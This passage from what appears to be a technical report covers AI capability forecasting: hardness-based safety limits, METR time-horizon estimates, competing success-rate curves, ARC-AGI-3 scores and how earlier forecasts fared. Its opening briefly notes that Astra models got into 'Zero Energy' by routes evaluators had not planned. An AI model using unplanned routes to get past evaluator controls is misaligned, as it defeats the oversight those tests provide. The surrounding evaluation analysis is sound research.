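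Attackers can also usually avoid the hard problem. Someone who can't break the encryption may be able to steal the key or trick its owner into opening the file. The Astra models got into Zero Energy by routes AISI had not planned, so evaluators can't assume they know every route.

Failures on the puzzles in capability tests are even weaker evidence for such a limit. The satisfiability formulas that language models failed on were small enough for a conventional solver, and a model with access to one could use it. To establish the limit, an evaluator would have to find instances that the best available software cannot solve, and then show that the harm depends on solving instances like those.

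Even then, the limit would depend on current knowledge of algorithms. Random XORSAT is extremely hard for many solvers but easy with Gaussian elimination, and OpenAI's refutation of a long-standing assumption about 3-SAT in October 2026 shows that widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong. An evaluator who relies on such a limit should state exactly which problem must remain hard, and at what size, so that others can tell when a new algorithm undermines the safety argument.

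## Forecasting from task families of increasing size

Developers want to know whether their current model has reached a capability threshold and when a future one might. One way to forecast the date is to find the largest task each new model can solve, plot those sizes against release dates and extend the line. The forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster measures size.

### The same progress on different axes

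Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last, starting from 1%. If the error rate stays constant within a task, each halving doubles the 50% horizon. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi also doubles the number of moves, so the largest puzzle the model usually solves grows by only one disk:

| Halvings of the error rate | Step accuracy | 50% horizon | Largest Hanoi solved at least half the time | Success with ten disks |
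|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 69 steps | 6 disks | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 138 steps | 7 disks | 0.6% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 277 steps | 8 disks | 8% |
| 3 | 99.875% | 554 steps | 9 disks | 28% |
| 4 | 99.94% | 1,109 steps | 10 disks | 53% |

Across the same five models, the horizon has grown 16-fold, while step accuracy has almost stopped rising and the Hanoi limit has risen slowly and linearly. Sinha and colleagues give a general formula for the slowing rise in step accuracy. If the horizon starts at one step and doubles t times, the step accuracy is 2^(−1/2^t). The first doubling raises it from 50% to 71%, and the seventh only from 98.9% to 99.5%.

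For the Tower of Hanoi, it makes no difference whether a forecaster counts disks or moves. Going from ten disks to twenty takes ten more halvings of the error rate either way. The choice matters when forecasting other tasks, because the number of steps in most practical tasks grows roughly in proportion to the input. Updating 200 files, for example, takes about twice as many steps as updating 100. If models improve from six disks to ten, the office tasks they can handle should grow from 69 steps to about 1,100. A forecaster who applied the 67% increase in disks would predict only about 115.

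Search problems can produce the same straight line for a different reason. Suppose the computation needed to solve a formula with n variables grows as 2^(cn). Doubling the computing power adds only 1/c variables. If c is 0.1, that is ten variables, and going from 100 variables to 200 takes 1,024 times as much computing power. The slow growth here reflects slow progress on practical problems, because the number of variables is often the practical size of the problem, such as the number of deliveries to schedule. A better algorithm can help much more than extra computing power, since halving c doubles the number of variables that the same computing power can handle. A forecaster who sees a limit rising by a fixed amount each year therefore has to find out whether larger instances need more steps or more search.

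### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known forecast of this kind measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) at METR, an evaluation nonprofit, introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task several times.

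METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses the same logistic curve as the invented test of logic formulas, but with human time t in place of the number of copied variables: p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

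The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be far from 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimated horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

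METR's suite has no single parameter that scales its tasks, like the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi. Its longer tasks are different tasks, and they may need skills the shorter ones don't. METR also leaves out tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### The estimates and where they become unreliable

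METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table shows some of these, along with the later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
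| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

All but the last row predate a correction in March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days. For models released since 2023, the estimate is 131 days (interval 107 to 161). METR's older suite gave 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks alone changed the estimate by a fifth. Counting only models released since 2024 shortens the doubling time to 89 days. These differences matter in a long forecast, since doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year, and doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

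METR ran short of hard tasks in early 2026. The larger suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counted above eight hours at least some of the time. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

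When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the shape of the fitted curve strongly affects the estimate. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the logistic curve, and without them it fell more steeply. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the estimate to just over seven hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public research tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

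*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, came out on 20 November with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

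The update also included work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on automatically scored tasks therefore doesn't imply one on research as a whole.

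### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's original data. Under it, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length in human time, just as a constant step error rate makes success fall exponentially with the number of steps. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because it has to get through both days.

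Under the model, the horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Kwa and colleagues had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

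Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's logistic one by eye and judged that they fitted about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter and the logistic has two, but he called for a formal test. People's results already looked different. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which should have meant about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

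In January 2026, Hamilton tested the half-life model more formally by fitting Weibull curves, in which the success rate is 2^(−(t/h)^κ). The half-life model is the case where κ is 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model, which means the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, compared with 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

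The curves disagree most about very reliable performance. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, typical values of κ and β give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 3 h 52 min | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 3 h | 7 minutes | 20% |

METR tested each curve on task families it had left out of the fit and, like Hamilton, found that the Weibull and logistic curves performed about equally well. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. A forecaster can't yet tell which 99% horizon is right, and should be wary of any forecast about work that needs that level of reliability.

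A declining failure rate on METR's tasks is compatible with the puzzle experiments, in which models made more errors as tasks got longer. An agent working on software can run its code and fix mistakes. METR's data also combine easy and hard tasks, which can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

GPT-5's results support this second explanation. If each attempt at a task at its horizon were an independent coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. But GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks, so most of the uncertainty must come from which task it gets, not from chance failures along the way. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the curve without assuming a series of steps. It treats an attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, with the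 task's length as its playing strength. In the simplest version, an agent with strength h beats a task of strength t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β equal to 1.

### Is human time a good axis?

METR's chart assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by letting the effect of a doubling vary with task length. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look equally large on the chart.

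The same thing could happen beyond the current range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the old relationship. The horizon will rise sharply if month-long tasks are little harder for AI than week-long ones, but if they are much harder, it will stall even though the models keep improving at the same rate.

The upward trend is more secure. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's chart. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change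 if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

### When a cliff moves all at once

Extending a trend line assumes that the next improvement will resemble the previous ones, which may not hold when a new training method arrives. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps in one response without written working, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. A forecaster who had looked only at models without reasoning training would have had no reason to expect so large a jump.

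Tools and changes to the setup can move a cliff without any new training. Access to Python moved it for o4-mini on River Crossing, and asking for one move per call, with voting, moved it for the Tower of Hanoi. If each halving of the error rate adds one disk, a forecast based on falling error rates would have put MAKER's twenty disks twelve halvings beyond the usual limit of about eight.

Extrapolation can also be too optimistic. If larger instances contain a few positions that a model consistently gets wrong, as in Checker Jumping, a steady fall in its average error rate won't move the cliff to larger sizes until the model gets those positions right.

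Scores near zero are especially hard to extrapolate because they have almost no slope to measure. In the first table, the error rate halves from each model to the next, but success with ten disks is under 1% for the first two models and passes 50% three halvings later.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, shows how quickly such scores can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

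The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the setup, since the model was the same. The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is harder to explain, because the models, their training and developers' effort on the test could all have changed over those eight months. In March, the history of similar tests would have been a better guide to later scores than the current score. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't increase the size of one puzzle step by step, so it is evidence about near-zero scores in general and doesn't show how fast a cliff on a scalable puzzle will move.

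### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a median of 24 because growth might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". If a working week is 40 hours, the November result is at about the forecast's 80th percentile. The long-run trend was further off than Cotra's adjusted forecast, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks in between.

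*METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

Forecasts that apply METR's trend to everyday work have done worse. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. Naam estimated METR horizons from models' scores on a multi-benchmark index by the research group Epoch AI. At an 80% success rate, these horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high against both companies' data.

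OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. On METR's curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete between about 83% and 93% of three-hour tasks, depending on β. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the tasks, since METR's are self-contained and have clear instructions, while research inside a company depends on context and is harder to score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI. None of the six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on its real work tasks.

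The growth rates may be closer than the levels. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% by October. On METR's curve, that rise means the horizon doubled roughly every three to five months. This estimate is rough because staff may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. Naam also finds that, from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. Still, a benchmark can be a reasonable guide to how fast models are improving at work even if it is a poor guide to what they can do there today.

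### What to report besides the cliff's position

A forecast needs a starting point and a growth rate, and the position of a cliff gives only the first. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times lead to quite different dates:

| Target for the 50% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 5 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
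| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 22 months | 32 months | 48 months |

OpenAI still described Astra as upcoming in August, and METR's November update put it at about a working week, which fits the middle column best. Uncertainty about the starting point matters more than the growth rate for the nearer target. With a doubling time of 131 days, reaching 40 hours would take more than a year from the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours, while the upper end, 66 hours, is already past that mark. For the distant target, the choice of growth rate matters more, and the forecast also relies on tasks far longer than any METR had timed people on.

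A forecaster who reports a cliff should therefore also report:

- The size of the task in steps, human time and computing cost, as far as each is known, so that readers can tell slow progress from an axis that hides fast progress.
- The success rate at several sizes, including small ones where the model still usually succeeds, and the same curve for earlier models.
- The horizon at the success rate that matters for the decision. Someone relying on a model for routine work may need 99%, whereas a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.
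- The number of tasks near and above the estimated horizon, and how many of them people have actually completed under timed conditions.
- The tools, output budget and number of attempts, with the best result from any other setup.
- The range of growth rates that the data allow, including estimates from different periods and task sets.
- A date and a result that would show the forecast to be wrong, such as a model reaching the 40-hour mark in half the expected time.
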